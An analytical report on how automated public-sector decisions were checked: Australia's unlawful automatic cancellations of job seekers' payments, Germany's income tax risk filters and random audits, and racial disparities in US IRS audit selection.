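Every check compares a decision with a standard. If the standard contains the same mistake as the decision, the two match and the reader can't detect the mistake, so reader sensitivity is zero. The Ombudsman asked both agencies how they assured the quality of cancellations, and their answers show how this happened several times.

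DEWR reviewed demerits, the histories of people with four demerits, and the cases of people who had just entered the Penalty Zone or whom Services Australia had found capable of doing their tasks. Reviewers compared what the provider had done with the rules for scheduling appointments, recording failures and serving clients. They checked the content of individual decisions, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that little of this work tested whether the computer system followed the Act. The reviews also focused on the stages leading up to the Penalty Zone, but a cancellation came three failures later.

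Staff who checked these decisions could recognise one based on wrong or missing facts, but not one based on a superseded law. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, DEWR's desk reviews removed almost one in five of the failures that providers had recorded. Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024 and rejected 27% of them, or about 4,900, often because the person had been ill or had misunderstood the requirement. This success in catching factual errors may well have made the whole process look sound.

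DEWR also tested its software before each release by comparing the code and workflows with its business rules, the written instructions programmers work from. Those rules still made cancellation automatic when an excuse was rejected, so software that cancelled automatically would pass. The tests also took place only before a new release, but here the law changed while the software stayed the same. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not confirm that the tests compared the system with the law, although the office advises agencies in its own guide to start testing from the legislation.

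The Quality Management Application, which Services Australia used to check decisions, came closest to the right comparison because its checkers asked whether each decision was consistent with legislation, policy and operational messages to staff. In principle, this should have caught the fault. But the checkers worked in an agency that believed automatic cancellation was lawful, and DEWR had said in 2021 that it would leave the process in the official guide to social security law unchanged. A checker who looked up the guide instead of the Act would have found the old procedure and approved the file.

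Each file would show the job seeker's excuse, the officer's reasons for rejecting it and an immediate cancellation, but no sign that the officer had considered whether to cancel. A reviewer could easily miss that omission without knowing that the entry should be there, but one who knew the amended wording could have found the fault in any one of the 985 files. There were about 36 files a month, few enough to read them all.

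Services Australia had set up another safeguard in October 2021, the Adverse Customer Event Response team, which investigates cases where a customer has suffered serious harm. The team was unlikely to pick up the unlawful cancellations unless somebody already suspected a mistake, even though losing a month's income might count as serious harm. It looked for evidence such as poor administration by the agency, and an automatic cancellation looked like proper administration to everyone involved.

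As the last check, the agencies' agreement required Services Australia to give DEWR "case studies" of penalties and capability assessments on request. DEWR could compare these examples with its own policy, but that policy was mistaken. The Commonwealth Ombudsman doubted that the case studies would have helped either agency.

The agencies also listed training, guidance for providers, and agency-wide instructions on risk. None of these involved checking a cancellation against the Act. An outside law firm reviewed the guidance for officers in 2024, but it finished after DEWR had learned of the problem.

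The 2022 amending Act required DEWR's Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as fairness and transparency in automated services. DEWR drafted one that included quality assurance of technological processes, then postponed it to wait for a government-wide policy on automated decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thinks the framework's safeguards could have reduced the risk of the error. This is plausible but far from certain, because DEWR said the draft mostly put existing protections into law, and those protections had failed to detect the fault.

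Complaints were unlikely to expose the error either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the template letter that Services Australia sent after a cancellation. In it, the agency told people that they had no reasonable excuse, without saying why, and mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end. Anyone who objected would naturally argue that they did have a reasonable excuse. A job seeker would have had to understand the amendment better than the two agencies did to object that the officer had failed to exercise a discretion.

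A model trained on cancellations from before 2022 could reproduce the same error, because it would learn that a rejected excuse leads to cancellation. If staff also labelled the test cases under the old rule, the model could score perfectly on them and still produce unlawful decisions.

### How the known faults came to light

The unlawful cancellations were one of several faults in the system. A timeline from the Commonwealth Ombudsman shows who found each one.

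| Fault | When it began | When and how DEWR learned of it | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First IT error: people stayed too long in the Penalty Zone | July 2018 | April 2020, by its IT area | 1,165, together with the second error |
| Second IT error: same effect, by a different route | After policy changes in December 2020 | June 2021, method not given | Included above |
| Automatic cancellation without the discretion | April 2022 | September 2023, from external lawyers advising on a separate issue | 964 |
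| Third IT error: people stayed in the Penalty Zone after DEWR removed a demerit | With the fixes for the first two errors | February 2024, by regular assurance | 73 |
| Fourth IT error: people entered the Penalty Zone before their capability assessment was complete | July 2018 | May 2024, by comparing business rules with what the system did | 88 |
| Fifth IT error: people had two days too few to reconnect with their provider before cancellation | Not given | September 2024, method not given | Under investigation in November 2024 |

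Technical and compliance staff found faults through routine work. In the first, third and fourth errors, the software departed from what DEWR wanted it to do, and staff who knew what DEWR wanted could see the difference. Finding an error could still take a long time. The fourth had existed since the scheme began, almost six years before staff found it.

The unlawful cancellations were different because the software worked as DEWR intended. Finding the fault required a legal review to compare DEWR's intentions with the Act, which is a separate task from checking files or testing software. The reviewer needs the current law, the business rules and an accurate description of what the software does, but may not need any individual decision records. The review also needs its own trigger, because a yearly review could have left this fault running for months. A review each time Parliament amended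 the Act would have come before the first unlawful cancellation.

Having lawyers is not enough, however. DEWR's legal team worked on the amendment but missed its effect, because nobody had fully explained the automated process to them and they did not ask. DEWR found out partly by luck, as the external lawyers who raised the problem had not been looking for it. In its guidance, the Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies that the courts have not clearly decided whether a person must exercise every discretion, and advises them to get independent legal advice before automating one.

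The fifth error may be the largest. It concerns the same provision as the 45 late cancellations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites a September 2025 *Guardian* article on an analysis that found more than 300,000 people had their payments illegally cancelled. *Centrelink Scandal* (2026), an undated secondhand account, attributes the analysis to the advocacy group Economic Justice Australia. It reports that DEWR, which had first admitted to 9,510 cases, accepted a figure of about 300,000 but said that 55–70% of the people had lost eligibility because they had found paid work. The account is a weak source, and these numbers need confirmation. If they are right, an outside group found about thirty times as many cases as the agency first admitted.

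Services Australia had a similar problem with pensions. According to iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules*, a federal audit described an error that entered the age pension system with an update in June 2010, remained unresolved for a decade and led to A$19.8 million in overpayments. The agency's tests had missed it. Staff had learned to trust the system's calculations, so they would accept them even when they were wrong. They also had little training in doing the calculations by hand and no separate process for checking them. Services Australia could not produce a document listing the business rules.

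### Ten months from warning to pause

DEWR learned of the possible problem in September 2023 but did not pause the cancellations until 4 July 2024. It took almost six weeks to formally request legal advice. It received a draft in March 2024 and the final version in September, after the pause. Weeks, and in one case several months, passed between these steps without substantive progress.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman thinks DEWR should have acted without delay once the draft advice made the risk fairly certain. By continuing after that, DEWR made job seekers bear the risk that the lawyers were right. The Ombudsman does not say that DEWR should have stopped at the first warning, in September 2023. At that point DEWR had only a concern that lawyers had raised in passing, and a department needs some basis for suspending a penalty enacted by Parliament.

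The published figures don't show how many people lost payments during the delay. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the period, about 350 came after the first warning and more than 100 after the draft advice. DEWR later paid an average of about A$1,440 to each person it compensated. At that rate, 36 cancellations a month withheld only about A$50,000, while DEWR spent around A$1.256 billion on its main employment programme in 2024–25. A pause might also have weakened the incentive to attend appointments, an effect that is harder to estimate in dollars. Even so, the government saved very little by waiting for certainty, and each affected person lost a month's income.

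DEWR took even longer to tell anyone outside the department. It made no public announcement in July 2024 and did not brief the Ombudsman's office until 27 November, nearly five months after the pause. The next day it published quarterly data with a note saying that in July the cancellations had appeared to be incorrect and it had "immediately stopped" them. In its response to the second investigation, DEWR also dated its concern to July 2024. Both statements omit the ten months after the lawyers' warning.

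The Ombudsman's office was notified late, and until it was told about the fault, it could not connect complaints about cancellations with it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also found that Services Australia had not updated its letters. In February 2025, seven months into the pause, the agency was still warning people that their payments might be cancelled if they missed another requirement. DEWR first contacted the affected job seekers about compensation in June 2025.

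DEWR had also been slow to fix the ordinary software errors. Its IT area found the first in April 2020, but DEWR did not release fixes for the first and second errors until August and September 2023, after its assurance staff had found people receiving wrong penalties. The fixes then caused the third error. The 2022 amendment also applied to the one- and two-week penalties, but DEWR did not pause those until March 2025, eight months after it paused the cancellations.

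### The tribunal rulings on Robodebt

Australian agencies had recently ignored legal warnings. Between 2016 and 2019, the Robodebt programme used a faulty automated calculation to claim false debts from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The government collected A$1.76 billion before a court ruled the programme illegal. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, repayments and compensation now total A$2.4 billion, and the public inquiry found that the programme had caused at least three suicides.

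The Royal Commission also covered tribunal rulings against individual debts. The government did not treat these rulings as evidence about the whole scheme.

A tribunal ruling is more useful to a reviewer than an ordinary complaint because someone outside the agency, with legal training, has already compared a decision with the Act. The checks on payment cancellations lacked that comparison. A tribunal also does not have to accept the agency's reading of the law, so one ruling that a method is unlawful can expose an error that thousands of internal checks would miss because they rely on the same assumption as the original decisions. This works only if somebody reads the rulings together and asks how many other decisions used the same method.

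The Royal Commission reported in July 2023, two months before the lawyers warned DEWR about the cancellations. DEWR therefore had a recent example of what could happen when an agency continued with a doubtful automated scheme, but still took ten months to pause this one.

### The outside reviews and the repairs

In December 2024 DEWR commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to examine the system. According to Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, Deloitte checked whether the rules coded into the software could be traced to the law and policy. Deloitte finished in June 2025 and could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. It found unstable software, old design flaws that had harmed job seekers, and logic that did not match the law.

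Deloitte's work also needed correcting. Region, a news outlet, reported that a new version removed more than a dozen errors. Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) describes them as errors in citations and the reference list and says that the corrections did not change the findings. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes that the department replaced the final report again in February 2026. The mistakes are embarrassing in a review meant to trace rules to their sources. However, a separate investigation by the Ombudsman supports the main conclusion that the system did not follow the law.

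DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report and acknowledged that its assurance was "fragmented across legal, policy and operations". Services Australia accepted the five recommendations that applied to it. DEWR's Secretary promised in the *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) not to resume reductions or cancellations until DEWR could clearly show that the process was lawful.

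The second report criticises how DEWR compensated people. DEWR reviewed all 985 cancellations and decided to pay only those who would have kept their payments if an officer had used the discretion properly. It reasoned that the compensation scheme requires an individual assessment of loss. It recommended payment for 603 people based on its own records, but one later proved ineligible. It asked the other 361 for more information, and only 54 replied. Of these, 37 succeeded, and a second review of the records added 11 people. By 1 December 2025, DEWR had paid 604 people a total of A$872,964.

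The Commonwealth Ombudsman considers this process unfair because it asked people to find evidence from up to three years earlier to correct the agencies' mistake. The initial letter did not say when the cancellation had happened. The response rate supports the criticism, because some of the 307 people who didn't reply might have won compensation. About two-thirds of those who replied did, although people with stronger cases were probably more likely to reply.

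The second report also examines DEWR's oversight of the providers whose demerits put people in the Penalty Zone. DEWR could not show how it used the high rate of overturned provider decisions. It first said it had an app to flag warning signs, such as a sudden rise in demerits or appointments entered retrospectively, but later said the app was unfinished. When DEWR lacked the data to rate a provider on a measure, its rules gave the provider a "moderate" rating, which means that the provider meets expectations.

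According to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it. Services Australia did not accept the recommendation that both agencies review the immediate suspension of payments in the Penalty Zone and ideally give people five days to respond. It called this a policy matter for DEWR. Suspensions affect far more people than cancellations. In 2023–24, providers issued about 1.37 million suspensions to 734,220 job seekers, while 6,895 people received financial penalties. The welfare organisation ACOSS wants the government to end all these penalties and the whole framework.

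DEWR instead plans to return the framework to full operation in stages. According to DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*, suspensions for refusing work and cancellations for failing to reconnect with a provider within four weeks resumed on 26 October 2026. The cancellation provision is the one behind the 45 late cancellations and the disputed 300,000. The Australian Greens' *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026) attacked the plan when DEWR announced it in August.

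The cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful remain paused. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the current Secretary, Duggan (2026), expects them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, with a person involved in key parts of the decision and using discretion where the law requires it. An officer was already involved before 2022, so the change will help only if the officer actually considers whether to cancel and the record shows it. DEWR and Services Australia have agreed a protocol on who does what when the government prepares new legislation, and DEWR is mapping and testing the processes that can affect a payment.

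DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework decisions and information for participants* now commits the Secretary to stop decisions immediately if he has "reasonable concerns" about their legality. This is a lower threshold than the final legal advice DEWR was waiting for in 2024, but the page sets no deadline for deciding whether a concern is reasonable. In October 2026, DEWR began inviting people in batches to claim compensation, though anyone affected can apply without an invitation. DEWR consulted the public on the Digital Protections Framework in September 2026, more than four years after Parliament required the framework, which is still a draft.

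## Random and risk-based selection by law: income tax returns in Germany

German law requires tax offices to pick some income tax returns at random and have officials examine them in full. The offices draw this sample, but when auditors and inspectors in two states checked the officials' work, they found fault with between a third and four-fifths of the examinations.

Germany's states run the tax offices and share software that they call a risk management system. It uses fixed rules, not machine learning, to check the entries in each return, and sends the return to an official if something needs checking. Bavaria's tax offices had almost 5.3 million returns to process in 2020, and the software raised no query on 37% of them, according to the *Jahresbericht 2022* (2022), the annual report of the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, Bavaria's independent state auditor. The software usually assesses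 such returns by itself, and no official sees what is in them.

### What the Fiscal Code requires

The states had used these filters for years before the federal parliament set conditions for them in 2016. The Federal Court of Audit (Bundesrechnungshof, 2016) supported the bill in principle. The bill allowed tax offices to consider cost when deciding how far to investigate a return. It also set four minimum requirements for a risk management system, which are now in section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code.

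| Requirement | Type of trigger | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection of a sufficient number of returns for full examination by officials | Periodic sampling | Any error in a return, whether or not a rule covers it |
| Examination by officials of the returns that the filter flags | Anomaly trigger | Whatever the rules look for |
| A power for officials to select returns for full examination themselves | Anomaly trigger, with a person noticing instead of software | Whatever strikes an official as odd |
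| Regular review of whether the system meets its aims | Closest to a formal audit, although the tax authorities review themselves | Faulty or missing rules |

Taxpayers can also object to an assessment, but they are only likely to do so when it is too high.

The Code does not define a "sufficient" number. Rhineland-Palatinate selected 3% of returns at random until tax year 2018, when it adopted the 2% used by the other states, according to the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020). The state makes more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2% is about 26,000. An error in one return in a thousand would appear in about 26 of the selected returns, though finding it would depend on the officials who review them.

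### One return on its way through the filter

Suppose a Mr Brandt files his return electronically. He claims a commute of 46 kilometres, up from 21 the year before. He also enters a total of €180 for work equipment and other job expenses, and explains in a text field that €120 of it paid for legal insurance. The policy covers private disputes, so he can't deduct the €120.

The software first looks up Mr Brandt's risk class. Officials sort taxpayers into three classes by the risk they expect each to pose in future. Mr Brandt is in the middle risk class, so his return goes through the regular filter. A low-risk taxpayer's return would go through a lighter filter with different limits and tolerances.

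The Bundesrechnungshof's *Bericht nach § 99 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung über den Vollzug der Steuergesetze* (2012) explains that the filter works mainly with amounts. It compares an entry with a fixed limit or with last year's figure, and it flags some items that a taxpayer claims for the first time. Mr Brandt's commute has more than doubled, so the filter flags it and sends the return to an official. The €180 is below the limit for job expenses, and the filter can't read the text field, so the insurance passes.

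The official is instructed to check only the flagged item. She looks up the route, finds that it is 26 kilometres rather than the 46 claimed, and corrects the figure. If she had accepted the claim without checking, the filter would have treated 46 kilometres as verified the following year and would not have flagged it when the taxpayer claimed it again. Before the software was introduced, an official would have looked at the return afresh each year and had another chance to notice the error.

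If Mr Brandt's commute had stayed the same, no rule would have applied, and the software would have accepted the insurance and issued the assessment. An official would have seen the return only if a colleague had marked the file for checking or if the random selection had picked it, which has a 1 in 50 chance. An official checking a randomly selected return should read everything, including the text field, and would find the insurance.

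### Errors that the rules do not cover

The Bundesrechnungshof measured how many doubtful claims passed the filter. It examined returns for tax year 2009 in seven tax offices and focused on the most common job expenses. It checked commuting distances with a route planner and did not object to a claim merely because documents were missing.

| Expense | Claims without a flag | Doubtful claims among these (average amount) | Flagged claims that officials handled wrongly (average amount) |
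|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | 76% | 52% (€333) | 60% (€630) |
| Work equipment and other expenses | 85% | 60% (€155) | 68% (€605) |
| Second household near work | 21% | 100% (€591) | 39% (€1,530) |
| Meals while travelling | 43% | 34% (€361) | 36% (€1,233) |

For commuting, these figures imply that about 40% of all claims were doubtful but not flagged, while another 14% were flagged but the official handled them wrongly. Unflagged claims therefore made up nearly three-quarters of the doubtful commuting claims that got through, and almost 60% of the money in them. Handling flagged claims better would not have caught the unflagged ones. The filter also missed errors that hurt taxpayers. In the unflagged claims for second households, the offices on balance allowed too little. One person, for example, had sent in receipts but forgotten to enter the expense.

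The Federal Ministry of Finance replied that the remaining risk was fairly low and acceptable in minor cases, and that the offices did not have the staff to check every return. The amounts in the table are deductions, so at a tax rate of 30% the average doubtful claim for work equipment cost the state about €47. Checking it could easily cost more than that in an official's time, so the ministry's argument is reasonable on cost. The court objected that the law did not allow offices to ignore obvious errors just because they were small. It also thought the limits had in effect become flat-rate allowances, since anyone who stayed below them could deduct almost anything.

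To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the ministry needs to know how often the filter misses errors. Records of flagged cases can't provide this figure because they show only how often a flag led to a correction. Suppose officials review 1,000 randomly selected returns that have no flag, and 200 of them contain an error. If the officials recognise every error, they would report that the filter misses an error in 20% of the returns it passes. If they recognise a quarter of the errors, they would report 5%. If they look only at flags, they would report zero, because these returns have none.

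Officials therefore have to read the random cases in full, without using the filter's rules as a checklist. An official who looks only at the flags can miss relevant information, as could the Australian staff who checked payment cancellations. The problem is easier to fix in Germany because the official can find the information by reading the return.

### How officials read the random cases

The Bundesrechnungshof found that in 79% of the random cases it saw, the official had not followed up something that needed clarification. Some officials had accepted private legal insurance as a job expense, as in Mr Brandt's return. Some offices told staff to examine random cases intensively, while others asked them to check only whether the entries were plausible.

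That was before the 2016 law made full examination of random cases a condition for using the software. Later audits by state courts of audit suggest that practice had not changed enough.

The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz examined 1,164 assessments of 468 taxpayers, mainly to see whether officials had read random cases thoroughly. It visited the state tax authority and four tax offices. The random selection had picked 488 of the assessments, and the audit court found shortcomings in 293 of these, or 60%. A shortcoming could be a legal mistake with a possible effect on the tax or a failure to establish the facts, so the tax was not necessarily wrong in all 293. The court saw no difference in scope or depth between officials' checks of random cases and their checks of cases in which they only had to deal with individual flags.

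The mistakes in the 488 assessments had reduced tax revenue by a net €175,000. Offices had set the tax too low by a total of more than €184,000 in some cases and too high by a total of almost €9,000 in others. Officials had also failed to properly examine about €2.1 million more in income and deductions. The net loss is about €360 per randomly selected assessment, but multiplying that by the state's 1.3 million assessments would give an unreliable estimate. The court did not publish how it chose the four offices, many of the assessments were of the same taxpayer in different years, and a few large errors can raise an average considerably.

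The Bavarian figures come from two kinds of check. The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof collected the results of 22 inspections that the state tax authority carried out between 2018 and 2020. The authority had reviewed 349 random cases and criticised the work in 34% of them. The court's own auditors came across 20 random cases while studying deductions for supporting relatives, and they criticised the work in 16 of them (80%). The report gives no amount of lost tax for either group.

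Outside auditors may be stricter than the authority's own inspectors, which would help explain the gap between 34% and 80%. But the 20 cases also all involved one type of deduction, which may be unusually hard to check. The sample is so small that even if the cases had been selected at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 94%. The 34% figure, which comes from the tax authority itself, is better supported for Bavaria. Even that figure means officials had mishandled about one in three of the cases that were meant to show whether the software worked.

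### Why the reading was poor

One cause was that nobody had defined a full examination. National guidance called only for a deeper check. In Rhineland-Palatinate, the tax authority told officials to examine the whole case, but to fit the extent of their enquiries to its circumstances. Bavaria's instructions called for an intensive examination but left its type and extent to the official, who also had to consider costs. An official with a backlog could reasonably take such instructions as permission to work quickly.

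Officials also rarely had the evidence in front of them. Taxpayers now keep most receipts and send them in only on request, so officials often have to write to the taxpayer to examine a return fully. In Rhineland-Palatinate, they made such enquiries in only one in five randomly selected cases. Even when the figures looked doubtful, they left out simple checks, such as checking the distance to work or the number of working days.

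Workload probably contributed too. The Bundesrechnungshof quoted one state's instruction to take the current workload into account and avoid backlogs, and found an office that had let staff skip flags under certain conditions for half a year. Other parts of the system are still under similar pressure. The Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg found that about 800,000 entries were waiting for officials on three digital checklists in December 2022 (*Umgang der Steuerverwaltung mit digitalen Prüflisten*, 2024). These lists are separate from the random selection, but they show that a system can select far more entries than its staff read.

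The random cases alone are a smaller burden. At 2%, Bavaria would have had about 106,000 in 2020, or 22 for each of its roughly 4,700 officials. If reading each case properly took two extra hours, that would add about a week of work per official a year. A state that can't spare the time could have a separate team read 5,000 random returns thoroughly. That team would still have a 95% chance of seeing any given fault that affects 0.06% of returns. A smaller selection would deter fewer people from cheating, but the state would learn more about its filter from it than from 106,000 returns that officials skim.

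Poor records made the officials' work harder to check. In almost 40% of the cases it examined, the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz found that the offices had not recorded the taxpayer's entries correctly. Staff had often put figures under the wrong code, and sometimes under different codes in successive years. This made comparison over several years impossible, so a filter could not, for example, compare one year's commute with the previous year's. Staff had also changed entries without marking the change, so the record no longer showed what the taxpayer had claimed. The files contained few notes on what an official had checked or why.

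These faults also affect the regular review that the law requires. A working group of the federal and state authorities decides which rules to change, relying largely on data from the random cases. In Rhineland-Palatinate, the tax authority mainly reported the average extra tax that officials had found in these cases, which doesn't show which claims were wrong or what rule would have caught them. The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, Bavaria's court of audit, found that the authorities did not record how much tax each flag had gained or lost. The working group had reported every year since 2011 that its data were weak, and software to record almost all such results had been planned since at least 2015. The court concluded that the reviews were too piecemeal to meet the legal requirement.

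### The replies and the Bavarian parliament

The tax authority in Rhineland-Palatinate answered that it had trained staff since the law changed and that officials had processed most of the audited cases before the training. It said that officials were now correcting random cases more often and took this as a sign of improvement, which is plausible, although the court's report gives no figures for the increase. The authority agreed to review its instructions. It declined to have section heads sign off random cases because the federal and state authorities were already working on new rules for signatures. The court regarded its demands for clear instructions and more involvement by section heads as not yet met.

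The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof judged in 2022 that Bavaria's attempts to raise awareness among officials had failed. It recommended considering teams like those in North Rhine-Westphalia, where special units in some tax offices check the random cases. According to the working group, these units examine the cases meticulously and make valuable suggestions for changing the filter. This is encouraging, but the account comes from the administration itself, without a published comparison of error rates.

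The ministry first promised to consider such teams. The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) describes what followed. On 31 May 2022 the Bavarian parliament asked the state government to remedy the faults in the system. In November the ministry rejected special teams because there was no evidence from across the states that they improved the work. The court replied that there could be no such evidence, since only North Rhine-Westphalia had these teams. The ministry could have looked for evidence within North Rhine-Westphalia, where only some offices have them, by having the same auditors reread random cases from offices with and without teams.

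On 21 June 2023 the parliament's budget committee asked the ministry to report by the end of November 2024 on specific measures to improve the handling of random cases. The ministry replied on 22 November 2024 that it had discussed the subject in detail at a meeting of the heads of risk management and in various training courses, to make the tax offices more aware of it. The court then said that the ministry had taken up its recommendations and largely dealt with its concerns, and the committee took note.

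It is hard to see why the court was satisfied with the ministry's measures, which were of the kind it had called a failure two years earlier. Neither the court nor the ministry published a new error rate. The authority's own inspectors could have reviewed another 349 random cases and compared the error rate with the earlier 34%. Without such a check, nobody outside the administration can tell whether officials now review the random cases better.

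### Officials' forecasts about taxpayers

The risk classes also depend on officials' judgment. When an official puts a taxpayer in the low-risk class, that taxpayer's future returns are less likely to be flagged, so a careless forecast can leave errors undetected for years. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) covers 594 cases with 2,256 assessments from four tax offices. It examines the classes but does not measure how well officials review randomly selected cases.

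Officials chose and weighted the criteria themselves, so similar taxpayers could end up in different classes. When officials were due to review a class, they changed it in only 102 of 1,906 assessments, or 5.4%. The tax authority argued that most people are either trustworthy or not and seldom change. But officials did not have to record a review that left the class unchanged, so the authority could not tell whether they had reviewed the class and kept it or had never reviewed it. The court suggested that officials confirm each review electronically with two entries, the class and the tax year. The authority thought this would add a lot of work.

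The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof compared the risk classes with what the tax offices already knew about taxpayers. It found that only three of 88 people whose tax fraud investigations had ended in 2019 were in the high-risk class, while five were in the low-risk class. Of 890 employees whose returns officials had corrected in three successive years, changing the tax by more than €2,000 each time, only 8% were in the high-risk class. The share of taxpayers in the low-risk class ranged from 0 to 62.5% across the units that handle employees' returns, and the five units with the highest shares all belonged to the same tax office.

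The court wanted Bavaria to stop using the classes at least until someone had shown that they were worth the effort. The ministry denied that the two filters endangered equal treatment. By November 2024 it had received approval to compare the middle and low-risk classes, but the authorities were still examining whether they could do so. In the meantime, reading random cases from the low-risk class properly would show how much the lighter filter misses. It could also show whether selection treats groups of taxpayers unequally. Researchers have used random tax audits in the United States for this purpose.

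### Rules that the authorities may not publish

Section 88(5) also forbids publishing details of the risk management system where this could endanger equal and lawful taxation. If Mr Brandt knew that the filter ignored job expenses below a certain amount, for example, he could claim just under that amount every year. The trade union ver.di noted in its comments on the bill that the instructions on which cases to check would stay secret along with the criteria.

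Because the filter's rules are secret, an outside adviser can't point out that a rule is badly designed or singles out one occupation. The harm is smaller than it would be in a benefits system, since the filter chooses which returns an official sees and the tax itself still depends on published law. A taxpayer can dispute a wrong assessment without knowing how the filter works. But someone who always has to send in receipts, while a colleague with the same expenses never does, can't find out why.

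The courts of audit are especially important here because they can look inside the system, but their published reports are incomplete. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz notes that it took the secrecy clause into account when writing about the risk classes, so readers can't know what it left out. The Bundesrechnungshof had asked parliament to specify when publication would endanger taxation. The law as passed contains only the general test, which gives the tax authorities wide discretion over what to keep secret.

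The clause protects details that would help people avoid a check, but it need not cover how well officials do the checking. The courts have published the 2% random share, the proportion of random cases that officials handled poorly and the tax lost in Rhineland-Palatinate, and a taxpayer could not use these figures to work out which claim would escape a flag. The states could publish the same figures every year. Secrecy would also be less necessary if officials read random cases thoroughly, because someone who had worked out the limits would still face an unpredictable full examination. That threat is weak at present, because with 2% of returns selected and 40% of those handled without fault, as in Rhineland-Palatinate, a taxpayer could expect a faultless examination about once in 125 years.

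The audits all concern filters with fixed rules. Feldhaus's doctoral thesis, *Die Finanzverwaltung und ihre Algorithmen*, examines the legal limits of both these filters and systems that learn. Section 88(5) covers automated systems in general and sets no random share for either kind, so a state that let a trained model choose the returns would not automatically have to change its share. But the state would depend more on the random cases, because a model trained on officials' corrections learns only from returns that officials have opened. If they opened mostly flagged returns, the model would go on selecting the kinds of error that the old rules already covered. Random cases could correct this, but only if officials had read them properly. If an official skimmed Mr Brandt's return and accepted the insurance, the model would be trained on an incorrect return marked as correct.

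## Random audits that exposed a disparity: the US Internal Revenue Service

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, but *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates from IRS records that the agency audited Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of other taxpayers for tax year 2014. Differences in underreporting did not explain the gap, which the researchers could test because the IRS also audits some people at random.

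An IRS audit examines a taxpayer's return, not the IRS's own work. The automated decision here is the choice of which returns to audit.

### How the software chooses returns

Most of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers through the tax system. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it in 2014. The amount depends heavily on the number of qualifying children, who must be related to the claimant in one of several ways and live with the claimant for more than half the year. About a quarter of EITC payments are improper, and many observers blame the complicated rules.

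The main program for selecting these returns is the Dependent Database. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes it in *Tax Enforcement* (2024). The program first applies rules, for example by comparing the children on a return with birth records and child support records. A scoring model then ranks the returns that break a rule, and the IRS audits from the top of the list until it has filled its planned workload. From 2009 to 2024, the IRS used a scoring model built from patterns in past audits, which officials describe as machine learning. The system is therefore closer to modern AI than Germany's tax filters are.

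In 2014 the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited, and no employee reviewed the selections. The IRS conducts nearly all EITC audits by mail, most of them before it pays the refund. It holds the money until the taxpayer proves the claim, and generally refuses the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply.

The IRS's National Research Program audits a stratified random sample of all taxpayers, so a low risk score doesn't exempt anyone. Examiners check almost every line of each return. The program audited between about 13,500 and 15,500 returns a year from 2010 to 2014, and its audits made up about 2% of all audits of 2014 returns. A US law on measuring improper payments in effect requires some random audits of EITC returns, whereas Germany requires random selection directly.

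### Estimating race from names and addresses

Elzayn and colleagues had data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014, 780,627 ordinary audits of those returns, and 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. The method multiplies how common each of these is among Black people, does the same for everyone else, and compares the two products. It assumes the three are independent within each racial group, which is probably not strictly true.

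They then calculated the difference in audit rates in two ways. Let *b* be the estimated probability that a taxpayer is Black, and let *Y* be 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it didn't. The first method weights each person by probability:

Σ*bY* / Σ*b* − Σ(1 − *b*)*Y* / Σ(1 − *b*)

Someone with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black taxpayer. This mixes the two groups and tends to understate the gap. The second method fits a straight line to the audit rate as *b* rises from 0 to 1 and uses its slope as the estimate of the gap. It overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with a higher *b* face more audits for some other reason, such as low income.

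Under these conditions the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers checked the conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers whom they matched to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters state their race. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants.

The two methods gave estimates of 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points for the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. Across both estimates, it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Results were similar for other years from 2010 to 2018.

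About a fifth of the gap exists because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more often than other taxpayers. About 70% comes from unequal audit rates among claimants, though this share varies considerably with the method of calculation. On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Among people who did not claim the credit, the gap was only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points.

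### Whether non-compliance explained the gap

The random audits are needed to settle this question because they show what the software passed over. Ordinary audits of flagged returns can't show that, a problem that also arises with Germany's tax filters.

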